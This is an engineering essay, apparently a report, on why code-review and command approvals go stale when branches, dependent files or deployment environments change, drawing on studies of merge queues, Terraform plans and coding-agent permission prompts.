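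The up-to-date requirement was on for only part of the study, but the merge script had much the same effect. It took approved pull requests one at a time, merged the base into each branch, waited for the check on the new head, and then merged the pull request. It also gave GitHub the ID of the commit it had checked, so a push after the check would stop the merge.

From 28 September to the end of the study, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 pull requests that did not come from a dependency bot, or about one in four. There were three causes:

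| What changed the head | Dismissals |
|---|---|
| Somebody merged the base into the branch | 29 |
| A rebase or forced push replaced the approved commit | 51 |
| The author added new commits | 26 |

A rebase replays a branch's commits on top of a newer base, and a forced push overwrites the branch's history. Either can leave the diff unchanged or change it completely, and the records don't show which happened. A moving base therefore explains at least 29 of the dismissals and perhaps as many as 80.

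Reviewers re-approved the final version of 83 of the 84 pull requests before it merged. The exception was a production release, which someone approved five hours after the merge. One of the two engineers told Manji that approving again after a branch update that left the diff unchanged took "close to zero effort". This engineer relies on agents and automated checks to confirm that the diff hasn't changed.

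If the shop had used these rules, the merge script would have brought the cents change into the agent's branch, and GitHub would have dismissed the approval. The reviewer would have returned to the pull request, seen the same lines as before and approved them again in seconds. The platform prompts a person to approve S′+d only at this point, and total() appears nowhere in the request.

The engineer's habit is still sensible. The studies of finished merges found behavioural conflicts in well under one merge in a hundred, so there was probably none among the 29 branch updates. A reviewer who reread all the surrounding code each time would probably have spent hours and found nothing. But the engineer's habit would miss the rare update that does cause a conflict, and we can't tell from Manji's records whether any of the 29 did.

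### A stack of eight, and two conditional approvals

Agents at Bashi AI often split a large piece of work into a stack, a chain of pull requests that each build on the branch of the one below. On 14 October they had a stack of eight for a redesign of the product's interface. Only the bottom pull request was due to merge into the main branch. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes and wrote a review of 459 to 870 characters for each.

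The agent in charge then merged the stack from the top down. It merged the eighth pull request into the branch of the seventh, the seventh into the branch of the sixth, and so on, making seven merges in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the head of the next pull request down, leaving that pull request's approval on a commit without the newly merged code. Six of the seven merges therefore went through on stale approvals, before the required check had started on the new heads. GitHub allowed this because the team had protected only its main and production branches. The checks on those six heads began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all six passed.

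GitHub did dismiss the approval at the bottom of the stack, because the fold had changed that pull request's head too. The combined change came to 1,325 lines in 56 files. The engineer approved it about 34 minutes after the fold, the check passed and the change merged. All the code that reached the main branch had been approved in that exact version, and Manji considers the design reasonable. The second approval was also the first that GitHub had requested for the eight parts together, though we can't tell from the record how closely the engineer looked at the whole.

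The two approvals that an engineer gave "with one precondition" failed in a different way. Both were for the right commit, but the condition got lost. The engineer later opened a pull request for one of the missing fixes. Manji advises putting a condition in a request for changes, which blocks a merge. That works when the condition is a task that someone can finish. An assumption such as "total() returns dollars" is already true when the reviewer approves, so the reviewer has no change to request.

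### What the two engineers said

Manji asked the engineers, identified as E1 and E2, five questions on 18 October. They answered separately. For three of the questions, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Statement | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| I have read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing them takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's work | 3 | 4 |
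| I know whether a person or an agent prepared a colleague's pull request | 2 | 3 |

E1 has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings against real data before posting anything. E1 said the work has moved from reading code toward decisions such as whether to block a change. E2 checks the tests that the agent wrote and looks for needless complexity, and might well have found the stub in the shop's test that way. Manji points out that a person who checks an agent's findings, as E1 does, may share the agent's blind spots. If the review agent never opened total(), E1 would have no finding about it to check.

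These are two people at a company of three engineers, and Manji is their manager. Manji also directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. The stricter rules had been in force for less than three weeks, and saved transcripts of agent sessions came only from Manji's machine. The counts of dismissals are more reliable because they come directly from GitHub's records, but another team with longer-lived branches or a busier base branch could easily get a different split.

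### Merge queues and speculative builds

Testing each change on top of the ones before it is simple until the line gets long. Suppose three changes join the shop's queue in this order, and a test run takes ten minutes:

- A is the cents change.
- B is the free-shipping rule, now with the test of the real total().
- C corrects a spelling mistake on the help page.

A queue that handles one change at a time first tests S+A, which passes, so it merges A. It then tests S+A+B, which fails, so it sends B back to the agent. Finally, it tests S+A+C, which passes, but by then the spelling correction has waited half an hour.

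A speculative queue saves time by assuming that every change will pass. With S as the current code and A, B and C as the queued changes, it starts builds of S+A, S+A+B and S+A+B+C at the same time. Ten minutes later, A merges and B fails. The third build's result is useless because it included B, so C needs another run as S+A+C and lands after 20 minutes. To land C after ten, the queue would have needed to start S+A+C at the beginning as well.

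Seven builds cover every possible outcome for the three changes. If each change independently passes nine times in ten, their chances of being needed are very uneven:

| Build | Needed when | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| S+A | Always | 100% |
| S+A+B | A passes | 90% |
| S+B | A fails | 10% |
| S+A+B+C | A and B pass | 81% |
| S+A+C | A passes, B fails | 9% |
| S+B+C | A fails, B passes | 9% |
| S+C | A and B fail | 1% |

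For n changes there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible builds, so ten waiting changes have 1,023, and nobody runs them all. SubmitQueue, which the ride-hailing company Uber built for its own code, arranges the possible builds in a tree, predicts which ones are most likely to succeed and runs those in parallel. It also looks for changes that can't affect one another. In the example, it could detect that the help page has nothing to do with prices and test C by itself as S+C, which cuts the seven builds to four. Uber reports that improvements to SubmitQueue cut its use of testing resources by 53% and waiting times by 37%.

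The check for independence has to be right, however. If it wrongly classed A and B as unrelated, the queue would test S+A and S+B separately, both would pass, and the fault would reach the shop.

In *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019) describe SubmitQueue, which guarantees that every build step, including compilation and tests, succeeds at every commit on the main branch. The system had been running for more than a year when they wrote, and they say it can handle thousands of commits a day. The guarantee is valuable because developers who start from a broken main branch face failures they didn't cause, or build on code that someone will soon remove. But it covers only what the tests check, so if the stubbed test were the only one, the free-shipping fault would go through SubmitQueue and leave the main branch green.

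A merge queue is also a program that writes to the main branch, and it can have faults. On 23 April 2026, GitHub's merge queue began to produce wrong merges when it combined several pull requests and squashed each into one commit. Some merges undid changes that had just landed, so an approved change could disappear although nobody had proposed or approved its removal. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, according to GitHub (2026), which could not safely repair every repository automatically. It lasted a little over four and a half hours, according to the log in GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026).

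### Testing after the merge

*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google let changes land first and then tested them in batches. Google did this because the number of test runs grew with the rate of changes multiplied by the number of tests, and running them all became too expensive. At busy times, it took a snapshot of the code about every 45 minutes and ran every test that the changes since the last snapshot could have affected. A snapshot could require as many as 4.2 million tests, and the researchers saw delays of up to nine hours.

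Their worked example has 16 changes and 14 tests. Five of the changes, including the sixteenth, touched code that one of the tests depends on. The system runs that test once, after the sixteenth change, instead of five times. If the test fails, any of the five changes may be to blame, and somebody has to find out which. Real batches were far bigger. At the rate the researchers quote, a commit every second, a 45-minute batch would contain 2,700 changes, though their one-month sample of about 500,000 changes implies an average nearer 540.

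Only 1.23% of Google's roughly 5.5 million tests detected a fault that a developer had introduced or fixed during the month studied. Files that three or more developers had changed within a short time were significantly more likely to cause breakages than files changed by two. This fits the idea that overlapping work causes breakages, though the files that more developers change may also just be harder to work on.

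Anthropic ran into the same limit much faster, as it went from about 2,500 merges a day to more than 30,000 in four months. Anthropic gives the higher figure for September, but it looks like a peak. The blogger Simon Willison, who reproduced the company's chart on *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026), says it shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. At 30,000 a day, about 21 changes land every minute, and about 208 land during a test run of, say, ten minutes, compared with 17 at May's rate. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recalled the median run falling from about 18 minutes to 6, and even in six minutes 125 changes would land.

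A strict up-to-date rule could not keep up with 21 changes a minute. Each merge makes every other branch out of date, so only one change can land per test run, or 144 a day if the tests take ten minutes. Bashi AI merges about 18 changes a day, well under that limit. A speculative queue can go much faster, but to handle 21 changes a minute it would need about 208 builds in progress at once, each run on the assumption that all the changes ahead of it will pass. If one change in a hundred fails, the chance that 208 in a row pass is about 12%. Checking which changes are independent would help, because most of them are unrelated.

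Anthropic now runs its automated tests after merging and before deployment, according to Manji. In the shop, the faulty combination would enter the shared code, but a good test could catch it before any customer saw it. Until then, other people and agents would be building on a main branch with code that would ship nearly everything free. The arrangement also widens the gap between what reviewers approve and what customers receive, because a deployment adds hundreds or thousands of changes to the last released version, and reviewers approved each change separately against an older version of the code.

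The tests had become a burden before then. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that automated test jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and that the company patched its test-selection service three times before finding a lasting solution. Anthropic also replaced Git for its main repository with its own system, Scion. According to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Scion*, seven people built it and moved the company over in five months, and a test job now gets its copy of the code in seconds instead of minutes. Faster test runs leave less time for the base to move, though at this rate of merging it still moves a great deal.

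Unlike some other parts of Anthropic, the Claude Code team, which has its own repository, still requires tests before a merge, as Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. A merge queue then runs the checks again on the latest main branch with the change applied. A classifier decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. The team aims for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. From June to September, the number of merges more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

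That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the queue itself helped, because the team also uses review agents, security checks and gradual releases. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody noticed. And since the number of merges more than doubled, the total number of reverts may not have fallen.

Mergify, a company that sells merge queues, reports that AI-assisted pull requests break the main branch about half as often as others, and that the rate of breakage rises 16-fold with team size. The second finding matters more here, if it holds up, because a larger team has more changes in progress at once. Mergify counts the main branch as broken when a build or test fails, so a fault like the shop's would again not be counted.

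### Does pinning the approval to a commit solve the problem?

A team could apply Hossen's advice about approving whole snapshots to every merge, and merge only the exact snapshot that the reviewer approved. The reviewer would then have to approve S′+d before it could land, so no approval could be stale with respect to the code.

Approving a snapshot of the code is an improvement over approving a diff, and Bashi AI came close to doing this. From 3 October, every merge into its main branch had an approval that named the final head, usually after the merge script had brought the branch up to date. The method is practical at 18 merges a day, but at Anthropic's pace the snapshot would be out of date before the reviewer had finished reading it.

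But pinning fixes which code the approval names, and the reviewer may still have read only the diff. After the branch update, two comparisons are possible:

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| S′ with S′+d | The agent's new function and test, exactly as before |
| S+d with S′+d | The colleague's change to total(), from dollars to cents |

GitHub shows the reviewer the first comparison because it is the change that the pull request proposes. E1's agents confirm that this change is the same as it was at the last approval, and in the shop they would be right. The fault is visible only in the second comparison, between the snapshot the reviewer last approved and the one now awaiting approval. That comparison is the context delta for the code, and the rules don't require anyone to open it.

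Showing it to every reviewer wouldn't be enough either. In the last weeks of Manji's study, the median pull request merged 21.7 hours after it opened. At the average rate, about 17 other changes would land in that time, few enough for a reviewer to skim. At Anthropic's peak rate, more than 27,000 would land, too many to skim for the line that turns dollars into cents.

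## Approved files and commands that depend on other files

After someone approves a deployment or a command, the only later changes to the repository that matter are those to files the run will read, and these changes are usually few. An approval record that covered exactly those files could ignore all other changes, but someone first has to identify the files.

### A deployment that loads a permissions module

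A workflow is a file in the repository that lists commands for an automation service to run, for instance to deploy a new version of a product. A team can make the service wait for a reviewer before it runs a job, which is a group of these commands. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the reviewer opens the waiting job and clicks "Approve and deploy". The job then runs and can use any passwords or keys stored for the environment it deploys to.

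Suppose the shop deploys with Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from text files that describe them. In Hossen's simplified example, the deployment step takes two lines:

```yaml
# .github/workflows/deploy.yml
- run: terraform apply -auto-approve
  working-directory: terraform
```

The command reads the files in the `terraform` directory, and one of them loads a second directory:

```hcl
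# terraform/main.tf
module "iam" {
  source = "./modules/iam"
}
```

The second directory is a Terraform module, a group of configuration files kept together, which sets the deployed program's permissions. At the time the reviewer approves `deploy.yml`, the module lets the program read the shop's product photos. A colleague later edits the module to add write access, so that staff can upload new photos. The next deployment grants that access, although nobody has changed `deploy.yml`.

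A digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, would reveal an edit to any file the reviewer had included, but not the addition of a new file. Terraform treats all the configuration files in a directory as a single document, according to *Files and configuration structure* by HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform. The colleague could therefore put the new permission in a separate file without changing any existing one.

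Whether this affects a particular approval depends on which version of the code the job runs. A job that checks out the commit that triggered it will not pick up later edits, but a job that checks out a branch by name gets whatever the branch contains when the job starts, including changes added after the reviewer approved.

### Approvals that stand for weeks

Standing approvals leave much more time for the other files to change. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the user can choose not to be asked again. This saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in that repository, according to Anthropic's documentation. The rule matches the text of the command, but `npm test` runs a script named in the project's `package.json` file. If a colleague rewrites that script, the rule still applies. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

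OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a similar way. Under OpenAI's *Rules*, it compares the start of a command with a list of approved prefixes, and saves new ones so later runs can skip the approval prompt. OpenAI uses such rules internally for common harmless commands that mostly look things up, such as viewing a pull request. A rule for a build, test or deployment command is riskier, because the command runs code that other people keep editing.

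OpenClaw, another program for running agents, goes further. If an approved command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to the script's contents, and it cancels the run if the file changes first. If it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to create the approval. According to its documentation, this is a best effort and doesn't account for everything a program might load. For example, a second file that the script imports can still change unnoticed.

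### Authority sets, soundness and exactness

Hossen defines the authority set as the approved file and every other repository file that the run is configured to read. The set is based on references in the configuration, so a particular run may read only some of these files. In the shop, the authority set is `deploy.yml` and the configuration files in the two Terraform directories.

A tool can reduce a whole set of files to one digest by computing a digest for each file, listing the digests beside the file paths in sorted order, and computing a digest of that list. If a program loads everything in a directory, the record also needs an entry for the directory that covers the name and digest of each file in it, so that adding a file changes the result.

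An approval record is sound if it covers the whole authority set, including an entry for each directory that the program loads in full. Any change to a file the run depends on then ends the approval. The record is exact if it covers the whole authority set and nothing else, so changes to other files in the repository don't end the approval.

Hossen compares four things that an approval can cover:

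| The approval covers | Sound | Exact | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | Only if the run reads no other file | Only if the run reads no other file | Survives the new photo permission |
| The authority set | If the list is complete | If the list is complete and has no extra files | Ends when someone changes the permissions |
| A manifest | If its list is complete | If its list is complete and has no extra files | Ends when someone changes the permissions |
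| A whole commit | Always | Only if the run reads every file | Ends when someone corrects the help page |

A manifest is a file that lists other files with their digests. The approval covers the manifest, and a checker then verifies each digest in it. Terraform's lock file is a manifest of this type. According to HashiCorp's *Dependency Lock File*, it records the version and checksums of each provider, a plugin that connects Terraform to a cloud service, but not the versions of modules that Terraform downloads from elsewhere. Terraform selects the newest module version that the configuration permits, unless the configuration names an exact one. Those modules are outside the repository and therefore outside the authority set, but a reviewer could assume that the lock file covered them.

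### How often the other files change

To measure this, Hossen searched GitHub for workflows and policy files that depend on other files, then checked 30 candidate authority sets reference by reference. The sets were hard to establish even with a careful audit. Hossen left 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and excluded 10, seven of them because the list of files could not be completed. The remaining 20 sets, one per repository, had between 2 and 44 files, with a median of 5.

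Hossen then examined up to 500 past commits in each repository, 5,251 in all. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. The approved file itself stayed the same in 296 of those (54.6%). These were ordinary commits from 15 of the 20 repositories.

From these counts we can work out how each type of standing approval would have fared over the same history:

| The approval covers | Commits after which it asks again | Changes to the authority set that it misses |
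|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| One file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| A whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

An approval that covers the authority set would have needed renewing after about one commit in ten. This is a modest burden, and each renewal would be justified because something the run depends on had changed. At Bashi AI, by contrast, merging the base into a branch dismissed the approval even if none of the new code was relevant to it. If the record kept a digest for each file as well as one for the whole set, the tool could also show the approver which file had changed.

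Results varied widely around the averages. For workflows that deploy a release from templates and settings stored elsewhere, the approved file stayed the same in 145 of 184 relevant commits. For programs that generate workflow files, it stayed the same in only 1 of 24, because the program and its output usually change together. The frequency of asking again also varied, from about one commit in fifty for policy files to nearly one in two for reusable workflow steps.

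One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls from 54.6% to 43.6%. When Hossen resampled the repositories to allow for differences between them, the 95% interval ran from 35.6% to 70.6%. The search also specifically targeted files that depend on others, so the study can't show how common such files are. And it counted every edit, so a corrected comment in the permissions module counts as much as a new permission. But even at the low end of the interval, a check on the approved file alone would miss about a third of the changes to what the run reads.

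### Asking agents to list the files

Someone has to supply the list of files, and an agent that has just read the repository is an obvious candidate. In June 2026, Hossen had Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, list the files for four tasks: a Terraform deployment; a deployment with Helm, a similar tool; a policy decision; and a control task that depended on only one file. Each agent did each task eight times. Hossen discarded two runs in which the agent had come across an earlier reference list, leaving 62.

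In 59 of the 62 runs, the records covered every file that the audit had identified in the agent's workspace, and in 24 they were exact. Most of the others covered a whole directory, which is safe but leads to extra requests. In all 16 Helm runs, for instance, the agents covered 62 files when the audit had found 43, and the extra files included documentation and test templates. Helm loads that whole directory, so one could fairly count those records as exact too, which would raise the total to 40.

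The Terraform task had the same files and the same prompt in all 16 runs, yet the agents produced five different sets:

| Agent | Runs | Files in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 8 | The 43 files from the audit | Exact |
| Claude Code | 2 | The workflow and the whole Terraform directory | Sound, with extra files |
| Claude Code | 3 | Everything in the workspace | Sound, with extra files |
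| Claude Code | 1 | Every repository file, with the paths in the wrong format | A checker would reject it |
| Claude Code | 2 | Five workflow files and no Terraform files | Unsound |

A checker that relied on either of the last two records would accept any change to the cloud configuration, including the shop's new photo permission. But an approver would have had little reason to doubt either record, because both had a correct digest for the five files they covered, and the agent had correctly written in the accompanying summaries that the workflow used Terraform.

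The agents also could not reliably recognise when one file was enough. In another part of the test, the record had room for only one file, and the agent could write that this was insufficient. The agents did so in 44 of 48 runs on the tasks that needed several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the control task, where one file was enough.

Newer models would probably choose more consistent sets of files. But an incomplete list looks like a complete one, and a correct digest proves only that the listed files are unchanged. A checker needs another source to compare the list with.

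### Where a checkable list can come from

Hossen recommends that the checker compute the digest itself and treat the agent's list of files as a proposal. The checker can compare that list with the deployment program's own record of its inputs, such as a saved Terraform plan, or with a manifest that people have reviewed. A rule that covers whole directories is simpler but can still miss a file. In two of the three tasks that needed several files, one was outside the directories that held the rest.

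Teams that use Terraform already face a version of this problem. Many pull requests change Terraform files, and the program Atlantis previews what Terraform would change for each one. When someone edits a module in a shared directory, Atlantis by default doesn't run a new preview, because it can't determine which project uses the module. A team can fix this by listing the files Atlantis should watch, and an example from Atlantis includes every configuration file under a shared module's directory. Someone then has to remember to update the list when the project starts using another module.

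A program can also derive the list from the references between files. tfaction's *Trigger Terraform When Dependent Local-path Modules Are Updated* describes an option that analyses the configuration to find which projects load a changed module, so nobody has to maintain a list. Tiwari and colleagues take the same approach to ordinary code by computing a module's dependency cone (the module and everything it depends on).

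Most build scripts omit some dependencies and list others they don't need, according to Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2020), in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, who propose replacing handwritten lists with a trace of what each command uses. A release candidate of SLSA, a standard for recording how software is built, requires only a best-effort list of what the build needed. A trace is more reliable, but it exists only after a run, and an approver needs the list beforehand. A trace of the previous run would help, but it would miss any file that only the next run reads.

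The build program Bazel is stricter. It runs each step in isolation and blocks access to any file that the step hasn't declared, as *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) explains. If a step needs an undeclared file, it usually fails and somebody adds the file to the list. A deployment gate could similarly give the run only the files in the approval record. Terraform may delete a cloud resource if the file that describes it is missing, so for Terraform the gate would have to supply whole directories.

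### Effects that the record leaves out

An approver can have a complete list of files and still not know what the run will do with them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this separate gap in *Agent Approval Laundering*. Tying the approval to a commit doesn't close the gap, because it can exist at the moment of approval, before anything has changed.

One reported case involves Vite, a popular tool for building websites. Claude Code asked to install the project's dependencies, and the prompt showed the exact command. Once approved, the command also ran a follow-up script from the project's settings and wrote a file to the project's directory, neither of which the prompt mentioned. Package managers normally work this way, and the same would have happened if a person had typed the command.

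The researchers sorted effects into six kinds: starting a process, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container (an isolated space for running software) and calling a tool through MCP, a protocol that connects agents to outside services. They then compared 111 approval records with what the runs actually did. A record was incomplete if the run had a kind of effect that the record didn't include. They counted incomplete records three times, with more information each time:

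| Information available before the run | All 111 records | 60 test fixtures | 40 fixtures shared between agents | 11 runs in real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit fields of the record | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Also general knowledge of the command | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Also the project's own settings and scripts | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

General knowledge includes knowing that a package install usually writes files. The two real-project records that general knowledge didn't complete were both calls to a documentation tool. Only a 123-byte settings file showed that the tool was on a remote server, so calling it used the network.

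Of the 111 records, 100 came from small test projects that the researchers had set up, so the total of 40 in 111 shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday work. In the real projects, 10 of 11 records were incomplete, but for 8 of those 10, someone with general knowledge of the command could fill the gap. For example, most developers would expect installing packages to write files. The omission matters more when a program applies a policy to the record, or when an auditor relies on it months later.

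The six kinds are also coarse. In Wu and colleagues' example, the harmless and destructive versions of `make clean` both start a process and change files, so even a complete record of this type would look the same for both.

### Two runs with the same record

Zhang and colleagues prove that if two runs look identical in such a record but need different decisions, no rule based only on the record can guarantee the right decision for both.

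The paper's example is the command `npm run build`, which runs a script called `build.js`. One version of the script writes a file, and another writes the same file but also fetches something over the network. Suppose the team's policy allows the first and forbids the second. If the record contains only the command, the policy has the same input in both cases, so it must either allow both or refuse both, and either decision is wrong for one of them.

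Letting the rule choose at random doesn't help. Since the input is the same, the rule allows each run with the same probability, p. It is right about the harmless script with probability p and about the harmful one with probability at most 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. A rule that is right 90% of the time about the harmless script is right at most 10% of the time about the harmful one. The same limit applies to a person who sees only the command.

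The lemma no longer applies if the record includes something that differs between the two runs, such as the text or digest of `build.js`. An authority-set record would meet that condition. But a new digest shows only that the script has changed, not whether the change added network access or fixed a spelling mistake, so the checker still has to ask someone.

### The cost of asking

To give the approver more information, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that reads a project's settings and scripts before a run and predicts its effects. They tested it on 18 workflows from repositories they had not used to develop it. Half were low-risk controls, and 17 of the 18 ran. The predictions were exactly right for 13 of the 17, compared with 9 for predictions from the command alone. Effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3.

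Deciding when to interrupt the approver was difficult. The study's rule requested an extra approval if the program found an added effect, a warning, or just a script that the command would trigger. That happened in 17 of the 18 cases, including 8 of the 9 controls. In 9 of the 17 cases that ran, the command-only record had already disclosed all the effects, so the approver learned of no new kind of effect from the extra request.

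A looser rule, which prompted the user only about added effects or warnings, would have cut the prompts to 7 of 18. It would also have missed 2 of the 7 cases where the command alone left out a real effect. The researchers tried this rule afterwards on the same 18 cases, so the results are only suggestive. The original rule probably prompts too often for daily use. People already accept most of Claude Code's prompts, and adding another to nearly every command is unlikely to make them read more carefully.

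Zhang and colleagues' 17 in 18 measures requests at the time of a command, while Hossen's one in ten measures how often later commits would end an existing approval. A team could combine the two methods by showing the predicted effects once, when a user grants a standing approval, and asking again only when the authority set changes. Neither study tested this, but most interruptions would then come when the approver has something new to consider.

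## Environments that change between approval and execution

An authority set covers only files in the repository. A program also depends on the libraries it downloads, its settings, its database, the cloud services it uses and the credentials it runs with. Any of these can change while every file in the repository stays the same.

### One commit, different results

Many projects don't name an exact version of every library, so the build program picks one each time it runs. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, rebuilt old versions of Android apps from F-Droid, an app store that compiles apps from source. The rebuilt version of Joplin, a note-taking app, contained different code, probably because the build had picked another version of the zip4j library. Two other apps differed because of the Java compiler. F-Droid gets its default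 Java version from the machine image, the ready-made copy of an operating system that the build machine starts from, so a new image can change the result of compiling an old commit.

Settings can matter as much as code. In a HashiCorp tutorial, the reader creates a server in one cloud region and then changes the region setting. Terraform looks in the new region, finds nothing and reports the server as deleted, although it is still running. HashiCorp also warns that if credentials let Terraform create a resource but not read it, Terraform can't find what it has just created and plans to create it again on the next run.

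A database has contents and a schema, which defines its tables and columns. If an operator at the shop renamed the price column, code that had worked a minute earlier would fail on the next order. Wrong contents are harder to notice because the program keeps running. Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, ran a disaster drill with test data one weekend in October 2011. When trading opened on Monday, one of its desks was still generating price quotes from the test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator.

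The free-shipping rule can go wrong in the same way even if total() always returns dollars. Suppose the owner wants to adjust the 100-dollar limit without a new release, and the agent moves it into a setting:

```diff
  def ships_free(cart):
-     return total(cart) > 100
+     return total(cart) > settings.FREE_SHIPPING_OVER
```

An operator enters 100 in the test environment. In production, which serves customers, the operator enters 0 as a placeholder and forgets about it.

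| Environment | Limit | 20-dollar order | 120-dollar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 100 | pays shipping | ships free |
| Production | 0 | ships free | ships free |

The test of the real total() passes because it runs where the limit is 100. A merge queue would test the right code with the wrong setting, and an approval pinned to the exact commit would still be valid. Months after the release, the operator could also change the limit from 100 to 0. The running program would then ship everything free, with no merge or deployment for anyone to approve.

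### How Terraform ties an approval to the present state

Terraform offers the clearest existing form of transition approval. It keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages and what each one looked like at the last check. With the two commands that HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes, a change goes through five steps:

1. `terraform plan` reads the state file and asks the cloud service for the current condition of each recorded resource.
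2. It compares the result with the configuration files.
3. It lists what it would create, change or delete to make the resources match the files, and can save this list as a plan.
4. Someone reads the plan.
5. `terraform apply`, given the saved plan, carries out the listed actions.

HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform applies a plan file without asking for confirmation because it treats passing the file as approval. The approver has judged what will happen to the live system, which the diff of the configuration files may not show.

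*Terraform and the dangers of applying locally* (Atlantis, 2018) gives an example of an approved change that does more than its diff shows. Alice adds a firewall rule on her branch, checks the plan and opens a pull request. Meanwhile, Bob adds another rule on his own branch to deal with an emergency and applies it immediately. Alice then gets her approval and runs `terraform apply`. Her files don't contain Bob's rule, so Terraform deletes it, although her approved diff only added a rule.

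If Alice had saved her first plan and applied that one, Terraform would have rejected it as stale. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum explains the check. Each saved version of the state has a serial number, which goes up whenever the state changes, and a lineage, an identifier that stays the same across versions. The plan stores both values, and Terraform applies it only if they match those of the latest state. Bob's run would have raised the serial number, so Alice would have needed a new plan, which would have listed the deletion.

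Terraform makes other checks. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes an error that occurs when software has been upgraded, and warns about mismatched credentials. A reply to Justin-DynamicD in *Terraform, artifacts, and an incremental build pool* covers local files.

| Change after someone saves the plan | Result when someone applies it |
|---|---|
| Another Terraform run changes the recorded state | Terraform rejects the plan as stale |
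| Somebody upgrades Terraform or one of its plugins | Terraform reports an error |
| A local file used by the configuration gives a different result | Terraform stops |
| Somebody changes a resource by hand in the cloud provider's console | The plan still counts as current |
| The apply step uses credentials for a different account | Terraform can't detect the mismatch |

Terraform's staleness check misses changes made by hand because it compares two recorded states without querying the cloud again. If Bob had added his emergency rule through the console, the serial number would have stayed the same, and Terraform would have applied a plan computed before his rule existed. The check can also raise a false alarm. According to *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another thread on the forum, a command that only edits Terraform's records makes a saved plan stale even though nothing in the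 cloud has changed.

A fresh plan can also miss changes. It can't list a resource created outside Terraform, such as a new user account, and HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* adds that drift detection ignores any attribute the configuration doesn't manage. Even for managed resources, a normal plan shows an outside change only if a heuristic links it to a planned action, as *How does the remote state file get used* explains. A separate refresh-only mode shows the full list. The option `-refresh=false` speeds up planning by skipping the check of the cloud's current state.

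The timing of the approval also matters. Many teams attach a speculative plan to each pull request. Reviewers can read this plan, but nobody can apply it. Terraform computes a new plan after the merge, and HashiCorp warns that if the infrastructure has drifted since the first one, Terraform may make changes that nobody had a chance to review. The shop's deployment is riskier because it uses `terraform apply -auto-approve`. The reviewer clicks "Approve and deploy" before any plan exists, and Terraform then computes one and applies it immediately. HashiCorp recommends that anyone using this option make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform.

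By default, HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, waits for a user to approve each plan and discards a saved plan if the state changes first. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, it may also discard a saved plan that nobody has confirmed within a few weeks.

### How far builds and infrastructure drift

Researchers have measured drift in builds by running them again. Nanni and colleagues chose app versions that F-Droid had already reproduced exactly, and recreated the operating system each had probably been built on. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated Docker builds that had succeeded in 2023. Docker packages a program and its system files into a container image. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile, the instructions for building such an image. Malka,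 Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) had earlier tested Nix, a package manager that blocks a build from using anything it hasn't declared, in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*

| What the researchers built | Builds that succeeded | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 18,904 F-Droid app versions from 2018 to 2026 | 83.7% | 94% of the successful builds |
| 5,298 Docker builds from 2023 | 72% | None |
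| Dockerfiles from 2,000 GitHub repositories | 56% | 2.7% of the successful builds |
| 709,816 Nix package builds from 2017 to 2023 | Over 99% | 69% to 91%, depending on the date |

In the F-Droid study, 76% of the failures came from dependencies that the build could no longer obtain, and another 10% from missing source code. Older versions failed more often. *Where did we fail?* (2026) reports a similar problem with recreating old build failures from four embedded-software projects. Some could not be recreated, mainly because outside dependencies had changed.

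An approval is more likely to go wrong when the build succeeds with a different library than when it fails, because a failure is obvious and somebody has to fix it before release. About 6% of the rebuilt F-Droid apps, or some 950, no longer matched the original, and the researchers traced a few to changed library or compiler versions. But an exact match is a much stricter test than the same behaviour, since a different date inside a file is enough to fail it. The gaps in these studies also run to years, whereas a pull request at Bashi AI usually merged within a day, so the figures are more relevant to standing approvals and to old commits that a team deploys again.

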